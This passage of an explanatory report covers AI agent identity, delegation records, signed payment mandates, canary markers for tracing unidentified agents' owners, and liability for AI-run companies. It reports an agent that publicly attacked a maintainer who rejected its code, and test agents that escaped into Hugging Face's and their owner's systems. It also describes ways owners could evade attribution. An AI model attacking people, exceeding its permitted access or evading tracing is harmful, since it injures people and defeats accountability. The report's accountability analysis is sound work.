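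If the supplier's sales director rewrote the conversation about the couplings after hearing of the accident, the new version would not match the receipt. If he had replaced the supplier's software months earlier with a program that wrote false records, the receipts would match them, but attestation could reveal the unfamiliar program. If the supplier recorded nothing, neither safeguard would help, and the lawyer's best hope would be the comparison company's own copy of the conversation. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture cannot cope with a supplier that records nothing, or with operators in every role colluding.

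Some researchers want stronger proof of which program was running and for whom. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype that checks the owner's biometric data and then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which can show that a particular program ran without revealing its private contents. In the paper's example, an agent buys a laptop, and the merchant's agent could confirm within milliseconds that the buyer's registered program was acting for its registered owner. This would make it hard to swap in a different program or steal the agent, but it would not show whether the program had made a sensible purchase.

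The privacy problems of agent identifiers apply to these records too. The transparency log can store a digital fingerprint of a conversation instead of the conversation itself, but the entry still shows when an interaction took place. The shared identifier could let a supplier work out how many agents a customer uses and whom else they deal with. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting identifiers so that only chosen auditors can read them. That protects the customer's business secrets, but the injured operator's lawyer would then have to persuade an auditor to help.

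The proposal has no official standing, because the version of 7 September 2026 is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a "birds of a feather" session, a meeting at which engineers discuss whether the IETF should take up a subject. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the request's history. A session did take place in November at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco, and Flanagan lists it among the places where engineers there discussed agent identity. The IETF agenda set aside half an hour for the scope and charter of a possible working group and excluded presentations of particular solutions. Such a session does not itself create a working group or a standard.

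Replying to the proposal on a mailing list, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on how to preserve the chain when some steps use cookies or API keys and have no OAuth token to carry the history. Such mixed chains may be normal for years, because many organisations run agents on shared keys.

### Signed payment mandates

In payments, developers have tried having the customer sign what she wants before the agent acts on it. The signed instruction is called a mandate. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, published in September 2025, defined three kinds in its first version:

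- A cart mandate is for a customer who is present. The merchant signs the exact contents and price of the order, and the customer signs to approve them.
- An intent mandate is for a customer who will be absent. She signs a description of what the agent may buy, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date.
- A payment mandate goes to the card network and the bank, so that they can see that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present.

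The couplings order was placed at night, so it would have needed an intent mandate. The manager would have signed the mandate once, and any agent that changed its limits afterwards would have invalidated her signature. This avoids much of the trouble with nested tokens, because the supplier can check her signature directly, however many agents handled the order.

The mandate's usefulness would still depend on its wording. If the manager had signed for "shaft couplings, up to $5,000", the weaker part would have met her conditions, and the supplier could have produced her signature in its defence. If she had included the load rating, the mandate would have been strong evidence against the supplier. AP2 also lets a merchant bring the customer back to clarify what she wants when it is unsure. The supplier's sales agent probably wouldn't have done this, because the supplier's catalogue listed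 the coupling as equivalent.

Outside payments, a protocol called CIBA can similarly bring the user back to approve a request. The agent's request goes to the system that manages the user's identity, which sends a prompt to her phone, and her approval produces a new token. *AI Identity* doubts that this can keep up with agents working at full speed. CIBA seems better suited to a few consequential steps, such as accepting a substitute part, than to every message.

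Another draft submitted to the IETF applies advance signing to an agent's actions in general. The user signs the limits, the time window and a digital fingerprint of the instructions the operator gave the agent. Before the agent starts work, the signed receipt goes into a log that nobody can alter. This prevents the company running the agent from writing an authorisation after something has gone wrong, or from changing the agent's instructions and claiming that the user agreed to them.

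### How gaps compound

Small gaps in record-keeping add up over a chain. Suppose each link has the same probability p of leaving a usable record, independently of the others. The chance that all n links leave one is then pⁿ. The couplings order had four links: manager to purchasing agent, purchasing agent to comparison agent, purchasing agent to payment agent, and comparison agent to sales agent. If each had a 95% chance of leaving a record, the whole chain would be fully recorded about 81% of the time. With six links at 90% each, that would fall to about 53%. For a six-link chain to be fully recorded 99% of the time, each link would have to leave a record about 99.8% of the time.

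These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the true probabilities. The independence assumption is also questionable. If one company runs all the agents on one platform, its logs will tend to be all present or all missing, and a four-link chain might be complete nearly 95% of the time. Independence is more plausible when the agents belong to different companies. But people also delete records deliberately, and they are likely to delete the one that matters.

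Duplicate records make a complete chain much more likely. If both parties to each link try to keep a record, and each succeeds 90% of the time independently of the other, only 1% of links will have no record. All six links in the chain would then have a record about 94% of the time. This is a good reason for every participant to keep its own records, as Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, even if none of them is especially careful.

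### Whether anyone can prove authority at the third or fourth step

In April 2026, *AI Identity*, which drew on about 80 sources, concluded that no deployed protocol can prove cryptographically which person authorised which agent to take which action at the third or fourth step of a chain. Existing protocols work well for a single step. When a user lets an app read her calendar, the calendar service can verify both the permission and its limits. But if the app passes the job to an agent that passes it on again, the protocols can no longer prove who authorised the final action.

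The finding seems to have held through the autumn. Prasad and colleagues wrote their June draft to supply the missing rules for validating a chain. It offers six options, some of which show only part of the chain, presumably because a comparison company may not want suppliers to see who its customers are. The August draft on delegation between companies still says that recipients cannot generally verify narrowing across several steps. Darinor, writing in September, lists several products that give agents their own identities, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, but says the longer chain is recorded and not enforced. In October the IETF's OAuth group was discussing several proposals for agents, but Flanagan cautions that discussion does not make them standards.

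Prasad works at the software company Oracle, and one of Prasad's co-authors is an engineer at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Both companies would have good reason to use a working protocol if one existed. Their employees' effort to write one is therefore fair evidence that none exists, even though people who draft standards have some incentive to emphasise the gap their draft would fill.

The gap concerns only proof that a stranger can check. A company that runs all the agents in a chain may be able to reconstruct what happened from its own logs. *AI Identity* reports that the payments company Block already uses a combination of identity standards for its production software. Courts also regularly decide cases on emails, invoices and testimony, which fall far short of cryptographic proof.

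Signed mandates also fill part of the gap, since they can show at any step that the manager agreed to particular limits, but they don't prove that each agent received its authority from the one before. In the couplings order, the supplier could have verified the manager's signature and kept a record of its own dealings with the comparison agent. It would still have had to rely on the comparison company's word that the purchasing agent had hired it.

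## Finding the owner of an agent that carries no identifier

Signed mandates and delegation records help only if an agent's owner has set them up. Suppose an agent starts sending the coupling supplier's sales desk 400 requests for quotations an hour, gives no company name, and carries on when staff ask it to stop. The supplier has a complete record of the requests but doesn't know who is behind them. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem as finding whoever deployed an agent from its observed behaviour alone. A solution has to work without any help from the agent or its owner.

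### How many agents identify themselves

Few widely used agents carry an identifier that a stranger could check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an academic survey, documents 30 of the most widely used agent products. Gizmodo reports that 21 of them do not disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. Only seven publish both a stable user-agent string, which is the label a program sends to a website, and the network addresses a site needs to check it. Nearly as many send labels that resemble the Chrome browser's, and one, BrowserUse, advertises that it can get past anti-bot systems. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, companies defend such practices by arguing that their agents act on behalf of users.

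The index counts products, so it does not show what share of agents' activity is unlabelled. Even if the agent were one of the seven products with stable labels, the supplier would still not know who was running it, because such a label normally identifies the product, as "PartsBuyer 4.2" did, and not the customer.

A registry could supply the customer's name, but only for registered agents. Fraudsters have good reason not to register their agents, and careless owners may never do so. No one would think to register an agent that is not supposed to have contact with outsiders.

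### An agent that nobody claimed

In February 2026, an agent named MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions, and the maintainers had set this task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long and drew on research into him personally. According to the AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* page, no one had identified the agent's owner or the model it used.

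In the blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh complained of "zero traceability". The agent's public activity showed that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. That pattern suggested software was at work but did not show who owned it. Shambaugh asked the owner to come forward. He proposed that the owner prove control of the agent, without giving a name, by sending him a unique key and then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

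Six days after the attack, someone came forward anonymously as the agent's owner. They described the agent as a social experiment, claimed not to have read the post before it appeared, and said that most of their instructions were five to ten words long. They had also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. The statement appeared on the agent's blog, which is good evidence that its author controlled the agent's accounts.

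Even then, Shambaugh could not establish what had happened. He estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted without instructions, a 20% chance that its owner had directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human had posed as an AI. These are the victim's own estimates, but he had studied the evidence more closely than most. The owner had chosen what to explain and remained anonymous, so nobody could impose consequences on them. Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down, and it soon became inactive on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work.

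### Planting a marker for the agent to read

Chocron and colleagues point out that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people. Their owners are hard to identify because different companies hold different parts of the evidence. Many agents run on their owner's computers but send each decision to a language model that a vendor hosts. Nearly all the products in the *2025 AI Agent Index* rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The vendor logs each request under a customer's account but doesn't see what the agent then does. The supplier sees those actions but not the account.

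Chocron and colleagues propose to connect the two with a canary, a distinctive signal planted in something the agent will read. For the unwanted requests for quotations, it could work like this:

1. The supplier reports the agent to an organisation that vendors have agreed to deal with, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team.
2. On that organisation's advice, the supplier answers the next request with a quotation that has a random reference number, and notes the time.
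3. The agent sends the quotation to its model to decide what to do next, so the reference number enters the vendor's log.
4. The organisation sends the reference number and a narrow time window to every participating vendor.
5. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. A vendor that finds a match can warn the customer, suspend the account, or disclose the customer's identity in response to legal process.

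Nobody outside the vendor sees other customers' sessions, and ordinary users don't have to register anything. If the agent does not accept messages, investigators have to predict where it will go next and leave markers there, perhaps in a file that alerts them when something opens it. If they guess wrong, the agent never reads the marker, and they have wasted some time but haven't accused anyone.

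An owner who expects this can have another program paraphrase all incoming text before it reaches the vendor, which would destroy the reference number. Chocron and colleagues therefore also designed markers that consist of meaning or style. On a scam call, the investigator might play a caller with a particular mood and way of talking. A single trait, such as sounding anxious, isn't enough to identify a session because many real callers share it. The investigators therefore draw several traits at random from a long list, work them all into the conversation, and ask vendors to look for sessions that contain most of them. The owner may know the whole list but won't know which traits the investigators drew. Removing every listed trait would also remove information that the agent needs, since a scammer's agent that can't tell whether its victim is anxious will be worse at manipulating her.

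### How well the markers worked

Chocron and colleagues tested the method on synthetic conversations, on real web pages and on an agent attempting 15 security exercises. Random strings worked almost perfectly when the owner did nothing to interfere. The search found every reference code planted in a conversation, and every random identifier that was planted in the exercises and reached the model. Web pages were harder, because agents often strip a page down before reading it. When a language model did the stripping, even the markers that survived best were sometimes lost, though each survived more than 60% of the time.

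The results for markers made of meaning or style were more mixed. In these tests the investigators planted five traits:

| Setting | Traits needed for a match | Found when the owner did nothing | Found when the owner paraphrased everything | Found when the owner rewrote every listed trait | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
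| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Security exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The method is weakest against an owner who knows the list of traits and rewrites each one. Planting nine traits instead of five raised the success rate against this tactic to 84.7%. The rewriting also more than doubled the length of messages and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in them, which would make it harder to run a convincing scam. The owner could also have the agent drop any conversation that showed too many of the listed traits, but in one test that meant abandoning 84% of ordinary conversations.

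The false matches may matter more. If 10,000 conversations were under way when the investigators planted their traits, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches. A stricter test, requiring six of nine traits, cut the error rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but missed a fifth of the marked conversations. If the investigators were still in contact with the agent, they could repeat the procedure with fresh traits. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only about two of the 10,000 conversations would falsely match both times at the 1.5% rate. The errors probably would not be fully independent, because a session that happens to show many of the listed traits in one round is likely to do so in the next.

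Chocron and colleagues intend the result to be a shortlist for people to review. A list of 20 accounts is a useful start, but it would be a poor basis for suspending anybody automatically. The tests may also overstate how well the method works. The marked web pages and security sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more data, and the error rate for the security exercises comes from only 150 unmarked sessions.

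### Where markers fail

The method cannot find an agent whose model runs on its owner's hardware, because no vendor has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents, arguing that even sophisticated criminals prefer hosted models because they are more capable and easier to use. They cite an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against about thirty targets. That is some evidence, but vendors are much more likely to discover attacks that use their own models, so known cases probably understate the use of self-hosted models. Shambaugh observes that open-source models on personal computers are already widespread.

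A match also leads to an account, which may not belong to the principal. If the comparison company had been sending the unwanted requests for one of its customers, the vendor would find the comparison company's account, and the supplier would still need that company's records to learn which customer was responsible. An owner who had opened the account with a stolen identity would be even harder to find.

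Anyone who can ask vendors which account read a certain passage can abuse that power to identify the owners of agents that have done nothing wrong. A government could plant a marker on a dissident's website and ask whose agents had visited. Chocron and colleagues want vendors to accept requests only from authorised bodies, limit how many they accept and log them for audit. Those safeguards, like a registry's promise to wait for legal process, would not protect the dissident if the government decides who is authorised.

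Markers would have suited the matplotlib dispute fairly well, because the agent responded to comments on GitHub and a random string in a comment would probably have reached whichever model it was using. Switching providers would not have defeated the method, since investigators would ask all of them. If the agent used hosted models, as its owner's account suggests, the vendors' logs might also have shown whether the owner had ordered the attack. Someone would still have had to decide whether an insulting blog post justified identifying the agent's owner.

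### Who knew what at Hugging Face

The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested attribution under favourable conditions. The agents' owner, OpenAI, kept extensive records, employed security staff, and seems to have had no wish to hide. Finding the owner still took days:

- **11–13 July:** Agents from OpenAI's internal tests were active in Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped them.
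- **16 July:** Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent system was behind the intrusion. The company did not know which model the agents used and had reported the matter to law enforcement.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected.
- **19 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in one of its tests. Its staff saw no connection with Hugging Face.
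- **20 July:** OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and got in touch. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after the intrusion. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of an OpenAI server.
- **21 July:** OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

The details of what happened inside OpenAI come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August, so the owner is the main source. Independent reporting is consistent with it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* gives the same five days between the two announcements. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's disclosure. In its July statement,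 OpenAI accurately said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it did not mention that the discovery came three days after Hugging Face had gone public.

On 17 July, Hugging Face and OpenAI were in contact about the intrusion, but neither knew that one of them had caused it. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the agents' actions but could not tell whether they came from a hosted model or an open one running on private machines. OpenAI had logs of the agents' work but had not connected them with news of the intrusion. The companies found the link when the same credentials turned up in both investigations, in effect serving as an identifier that nobody had intended.

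An agent registry would probably not have helped, because OpenAI never meant these agents to reach another company. Searching for markers might have helped. Under the scheme Chocron and colleagues propose, any long enough passage that the agent read can serve as a marker if it is unique within the time window. Hugging Face could have picked such passages from its own systems after the agents had gone, and asked vendors to search for them on 16 July. This would have worked only if OpenAI had searched the logs of its internal tests as well as its customers' accounts.

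A fair objection is that ordinary investigation succeeded here within a week. Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods can solve individual cases, but doubt that investigators could keep up if agents caused many incidents at once. This is plausible but remains a prediction. Hugging Face also didn't need to know whose agents they were to stop them.

OpenAI might have benefited most if the agents' owner had been identified sooner. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance of the agents' actions. After leaving Hugging Face's systems, agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own network until 19 July. A match on 16 July could have alerted the company three days earlier.

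## Liability, revocation and legal personhood once an owner is known

Hugging Face could stop OpenAI's agents inside its own systems, but only OpenAI could switch them off everywhere. Once people know who owns an agent, they can ask the owner to withdraw the agent's authority and pay for the damage, and the prospect of paying may make owners more careful. OpenAI stated in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. This principle does not specify which person or company should be accountable, or what happens if that party cannot pay.

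### Withdrawing an agent's authority

Revocation means withdrawing an agent's authority so that services refuse its later actions. At the conveyor company, the purchasing manager could request this, and whoever runs the authorisation server could do it. Others can stop the agent without revoking its authority. The supplier can block it, and the vendor of its language model can suspend the account it runs on. The injured operator can only ask one of these parties to act. A court would normally act through one of them, for example by ordering the company to switch the agent off.

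Revocation is easiest when each agent has its own credentials. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a stolen laptop, where the IT department cancels one employee's access and everyone else keeps working. A company whose agents share an API key has to cut them all off to stop one, which gives it a reason to hesitate.

Authority is harder to revoke from agents further down the chain. The comparison agent may hold a token from another company's server, which may never receive the manager's revocation. Services can check with the issuer before every action, so that revocation takes effect immediately, but this slows each transaction and reveals it to the issuer. The issuer can instead send out revocation notices if someone has recorded which agents received authority. Without either method, the agents keep their authority until their tokens expire.

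How long a revocation takes to stop every agent in a chain depends on how long each new token can last. Suppose every token lasts 15 minutes and the manager revokes the first one just after it is issued, but the other servers don't receive the revocation. If each agent can get the next one a new 15-minute token just before its own expires, the fourth agent could still be working almost an hour later. If the rule that authority can only shrink also applies to time, so that no token can outlast the one it came from, all the agents stop within 15 minutes.

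None of these methods affects the sales agent, because it works for the supplier and never had any authority from the conveyor company. Somebody has to tell the supplier that the deal is off.

Revocation also doesn't undo actions the agent has already completed. The conveyor company would still own the weak couplings. It would have to return them under the supplier's terms or sue, and someone would have to take them out of the machines. Good records would help the company find every other part the agent bought on the same mistaken basis.

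The effect of revocation is less clear for orders in progress. Under American agency law, an agent's actual authority ends once the agent has notice that the principal has withdrawn it, but a third party who reasonably believes the authority continues can often still hold the principal to the deal. It is unclear what counts as notice to software. If the manager revokes the agent's authority at 2:00 a.m. and the supplier accepts an order at 2:10 on a token that still looks valid, the supplier has a good argument that the company should pay. If revocation comes after the supplier has shipped the goods but before the payment agent has paid, the company would have a debt and no agent to settle it.

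### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose an agent will cause harm H unless its owner takes a precaution, and investigators attribute such harms to the owner with probability p. If the penalty is F, an owner who skips the precaution expects to lose p × F, which equals the harm when F = H/p.

With harm of €1 million and p = 0.2, the penalty has to be €5 million. An owner who can pay the full penalty has an expected loss of €1 million, so she has reason to spend up to €1 million on prevention. An owner worth €100,000 can't lose more than she has, so her expected loss is 0.2 × €100,000 = €20,000. If a safeguard costing €50,000 would prevent the harm, she can expect to save money by going without it.

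| Chance of attribution | Penalty needed (H/p) | Expected loss if the owner can pay | Expected loss if the owner has €100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | €5 million | €1 million | €20,000 |
| 0.5 | €2 million | €1 million | €50,000 |
| 1 | €1 million | €1 million | €100,000 |

Better identification therefore does some good even when the owner is poor. If attribution were certain, her expected loss would be five times as large, and the €50,000 safeguard would be worth buying. Her expected loss would still be only a tenth of the harm, and the victim would recover at most €100,000.

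In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed people who cannot pay for all the harm they might do. They have too little reason to take care, and they take part in risky activities too often because other people bear some of the cost. They also have less reason to buy insurance, since much of a policy would cover losses they would never have paid.

Compulsory insurance is a common answer. In the example, an insurer covering the full €1 million would expect to pay out €200,000 if the owner had no safeguard and nothing if she did, so it could offer a discount of well over €50,000 for having one. This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard is in place. If it can't, insurance may make owners less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm.

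Penalties of H/p are also hard to impose on owners who could afford them. Ordinary compensation covers only the harm, H, so the rest has to come from fines or punitive damages. American courts reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than carelessness, and the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards much above nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Compensation and punitive damages together seldom exceed about ten times the harm, which is too little once p, the chance of attribution, falls below one in ten. Identifiers and records are meant to raise p, which reduces the need for penalties that courts will not award.

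Arbel and colleagues are most concerned with cases where the owner could not reasonably have prevented a particular harm. Even in those cases, the owner decides whether to use an agent, which product to buy and how many decisions to hand over, and a penalty can influence those choices.

### What current law provides

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The provision comes from AB 316, a bill that the governor signed in October 2025 and that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, the bill's author mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm.

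The section does not make anyone automatically liable. A claimant still has to prove her case under a rule such as California's existing one, which the state's Senate Judiciary Committee discussed as background to the bill and which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Defendants can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. In California, the supplier could not defend itself against the injured operator's claim by saying that its sales agent had acted alone, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen a customer relying on "equivalent" to mean the same load rating. Defendants can therefore still raise Matthias's worry about unpredictable machines as an argument about foreseeability, which a court can test against the evidence.

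The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies before anything goes wrong. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must record events automatically and be designed so that people can oversee and stop them. A company using such a system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that reorders machine parts would probably not count as high-risk, so these duties would not have required anyone to keep the conversation about the couplings.

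In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate EU directive on AI liability that would have helped people like the operator to prove their cases. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some circumstances would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims about careless use of AI therefore remain a matter for national law. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does cover software, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It requires an injured person to show that a product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

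### Companies run by AI systems

All these laws look for a person or an ordinary company to hold liable. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It would work as follows:

1. The owners register the A-corp and disclose who they are. A sale of the company takes effect only once the registry has recorded it.
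2. They give a master key to an AI manager, which can then spend the A-corp's money and sign contracts in its name.
3. The manager issues limited tokens to other agents, for example to approve purchases of up to $100, and can revoke them.
4. Anyone dealing with one of these agents checks its token against the public registry. A transaction outside the token's limits fails.
5. The law treats whatever an agent does with a valid key or token as the A-corp's own act.

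The fifth rule is stricter than the one for human staff. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not disown any of its agents.

The A-corp would also give AI systems something to lose, because a court could take away the company's money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to share control only with agents whose goals match their own, because the company could lose everything if they chose badly. A-corps whose managers did choose badly would run out of money, so over time each surviving A-corp should behave like a single agent with consistent goals. This would provide thick identity without anyone having to inspect a model's inner workings.

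This theory depends on AI systems planning ahead consistently enough for a threat to their company's assets to change what they do. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might take all the assets as dividends and close the company, which would leave the AI little reason to be careful. They suggest that an owner might prefer to pay a successful AI manager by letting it spend some of the assets on its own goals.

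Arbel and colleagues want the law to require agents that take economically significant actions to be registered, and businesses to check that they are. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused. A milder version would cover only risky fields such as finance and healthcare.

### Argentina's bill

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to reform company law on 29 May 2026, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that the bill would let AI agents run a company that signs contracts and holds assets, with or without human shareholders. A human would still be responsible for the company's debts.

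Critics focused on responsibility. One engineer quoted in PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* predicted "programmed impunity", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked the idea in the *Financial Times*. The Argentine legal daily Diario Judicial wrote in *Noticias del día* (2026) that the hardest legal problem was how to attribute intention, responsibility and proof when a business has no human operators.

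President Javier Milei replied to Harari in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), a communiqué from the Oficina del Presidente. Milei argues that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, it matters even more that claimants can identify assets attached to the activity. Harari had objected that nobody can send an AI to prison, but had also written that an AI would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, which would be its death. Milei finds these claims hard to reconcile, and thinks AI-run firms may be more cautious than human executives.

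Milei has found a real tension in Harari's argument, but fear of bankruptcy does not always make a company cautious. A company about to fail has little left to lose, so a desperate gamble may be its best chance of survival. That is true of human managers too, but they risk prison and their reputations if the gamble is illegal.

The government has since retreated. On 20 August, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, had announced changes requiring a responsible person or legal entity, which would rule out a company with no human involvement. Bullrich spoke of human beings who would be responsible, but also said that the governing body should include at least one legal entity able to control the automated systems. A legal entity can be another company, so if the law requires nothing more, a claimant might trace an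 AI-run company to a second company that is only a shell.

The bill was then before a Senate committee, and *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) still described it as a bill on 2 October. Abel thinks the bill reflects some politicians' and billionaires' fascination with technology more than a real business opportunity. A rival bill in the lower house, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (Cámara de Diputados), also covers automated companies, but it includes "human responsibility" in its title and provides for identifying companies' real owners.

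### Delaware's proposal

Delaware, where many American companies are registered, is planning a smaller experiment. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, in which an AI agent would manage daily business. A single person or organisation would own each AIC and have to keep it adequately funded. The AIC would have to log its activities and tell everyone it deals with that it is part of a test. A committee including the state's attorney general and chief justice would decide which companies to admit. Officials could suspend an AIC, revoke its authorisation or ask a court to dissolve it. AICs would not be allowed to engage in banking, and the programme would end after 30 months.

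Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, and Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework, so both have an interest in presenting it well. The plan is not yet law. Jenkins (2026) reported in July that legislators were likely to introduce a bill the following year.

### Whether these companies would shield their owners

Limited liability lets a rich owner deliberately put herself in the same position as the poor owner in the arithmetic above. Someone worth €50 million could put €100,000 into an AI-run company, and if the company did €1 million of harm, its victims might recover no more than they would from the poor owner. Milei is right that a claimant is better off with assets to pursue than with none, but the owner decides how much the company holds unless the law sets a minimum.

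Arbel and colleagues still favour limited liability. They argue that owners would lose their stake, and that courts could hold an owner personally liable if she underfunded the company, mixed its money with her own, or used it for fraud. The company also would not protect an owner who ordered the wrongdoing or had negligently created a harmful AI system. They also want limited liability to attract owners who could otherwise run agents anonymously. They would reduce or abolish the protection if experience showed that it was too generous.

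Courts do not always hold owners personally liable when a company is underfunded. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a case Arbel and colleagues cite, a taxi injured a pedestrian. The owner had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that underfunding alone did not make him personally liable. Someone could divide a fleet of AI agents in the same way, at lower cost. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and funding requirements to discourage this, and want courts to be less tolerant of it than they have been with ordinary companies.

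Delaware's plan addresses the problem by making the owner liable if she fails to fund the AIC, but someone has to decide how much funding is adequate for a business whose mistakes nobody can predict. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also mention exceptions for fraud and wilful violations of law, but not for negligence, the exception that matters most in a case like the couplings. Company law does not normally protect owners from claims about their own negligence, and the eventual statute may say the same.

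Spotlight Delaware reports that companies' incentive to take part is the chance to test an autonomous business with this liability shield. Jenkins asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, and mentions another lawyer's doubts that the shield would work. Few companies will have a reason to join if it doesn't. But if the shield works, the people they harm will depend on the funding rules for compensation, so those rules matter more than whether the law calls the AIC a person.

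### Whether they would speed up disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues suggested restricting AI systems' ownership of assets. A-corps would have human owners, but AI systems would control the assets day to day, and successful A-corps would accumulate more. Arbel and colleagues accept that this could leave AI systems in control of much of the economy.

Arbel and colleagues reply that AI will replace a lot of human labour with or without A-corps, and that the profits may otherwise go to a few AI companies. A-corps' assets would at least be visible, so governments could tax them and share out the money. Taxing people can discourage them from working, but this may be less true of AI systems. Voters could also ban A-corps from critical sectors or limit their size until they had a good record. An AI might still behave well only until it was powerful enough not to. They think such an AI would seek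 resources in any case, and that authorities could more easily find and seize those resources if an A-corp held them.

The comparison with a world of anonymous agents is fair. A registry of A-corps would supply one of the measurements Kulveit and colleagues asked for, the amount AI systems spend unsupervised. The political part of the reply is weaker, because it depends on voters keeping the influence that disempowerment researchers expect them to lose. A government funded by taxes on A-corps would resemble an oil-funded rentier state. The concern would remain even if AI produced many small firms instead of a few giants, as Milei expects, because people could lose their economic importance to small firms just as easily.

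### Whether existing law is enough

The conveyor company, the comparison company and the supplier are already legal persons with assets and addresses, so nobody needs a new kind of company to sue them. On this view, an agent is a product that someone sold and someone else used, and courts should ask whether each of them took reasonable care. California's approach fits this view well because it keeps the ordinary rules and removes an excuse. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki goes further, arguing that algorithms should be banned from running businesses because such companies would mostly be useful for crime.

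Existing law may even be tougher on owners. According to PYMNTS, a federal court in California ruled that a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that makes its decisions through software on a blockchain, could count as a general partnership. Its members would then not have limited liability. Argentina's government cites the ruling as evidence that current law fails autonomous businesses, but the law seems to work for people with claims against such businesses, because they could seek payment from the members personally.

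Supporters of new forms can reasonably answer that AI-run companies with limited liability may already be legal. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but Nay argued in a 2023 essay in *Science* that several states' laws don't clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. An owner who used an ordinary limited liability company for this might have the same protection as in Delaware's test, without having to fund the company adequately or keep a log. Legislators could add those duties to the existing forms whenever an AI system is in charge, which would get most of the benefit without creating a new legal person.

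Pope Leo XIV objects to legal personhood for a different reason. He told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News. An A-corp with a named owner is less open to this criticism than a company without shareholders, and it obscures responsibility less than an anonymous agent does. But people may stop looking for the humans responsible once they have a company to blame. An AI-run company could then become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame in place of the people who set it up.

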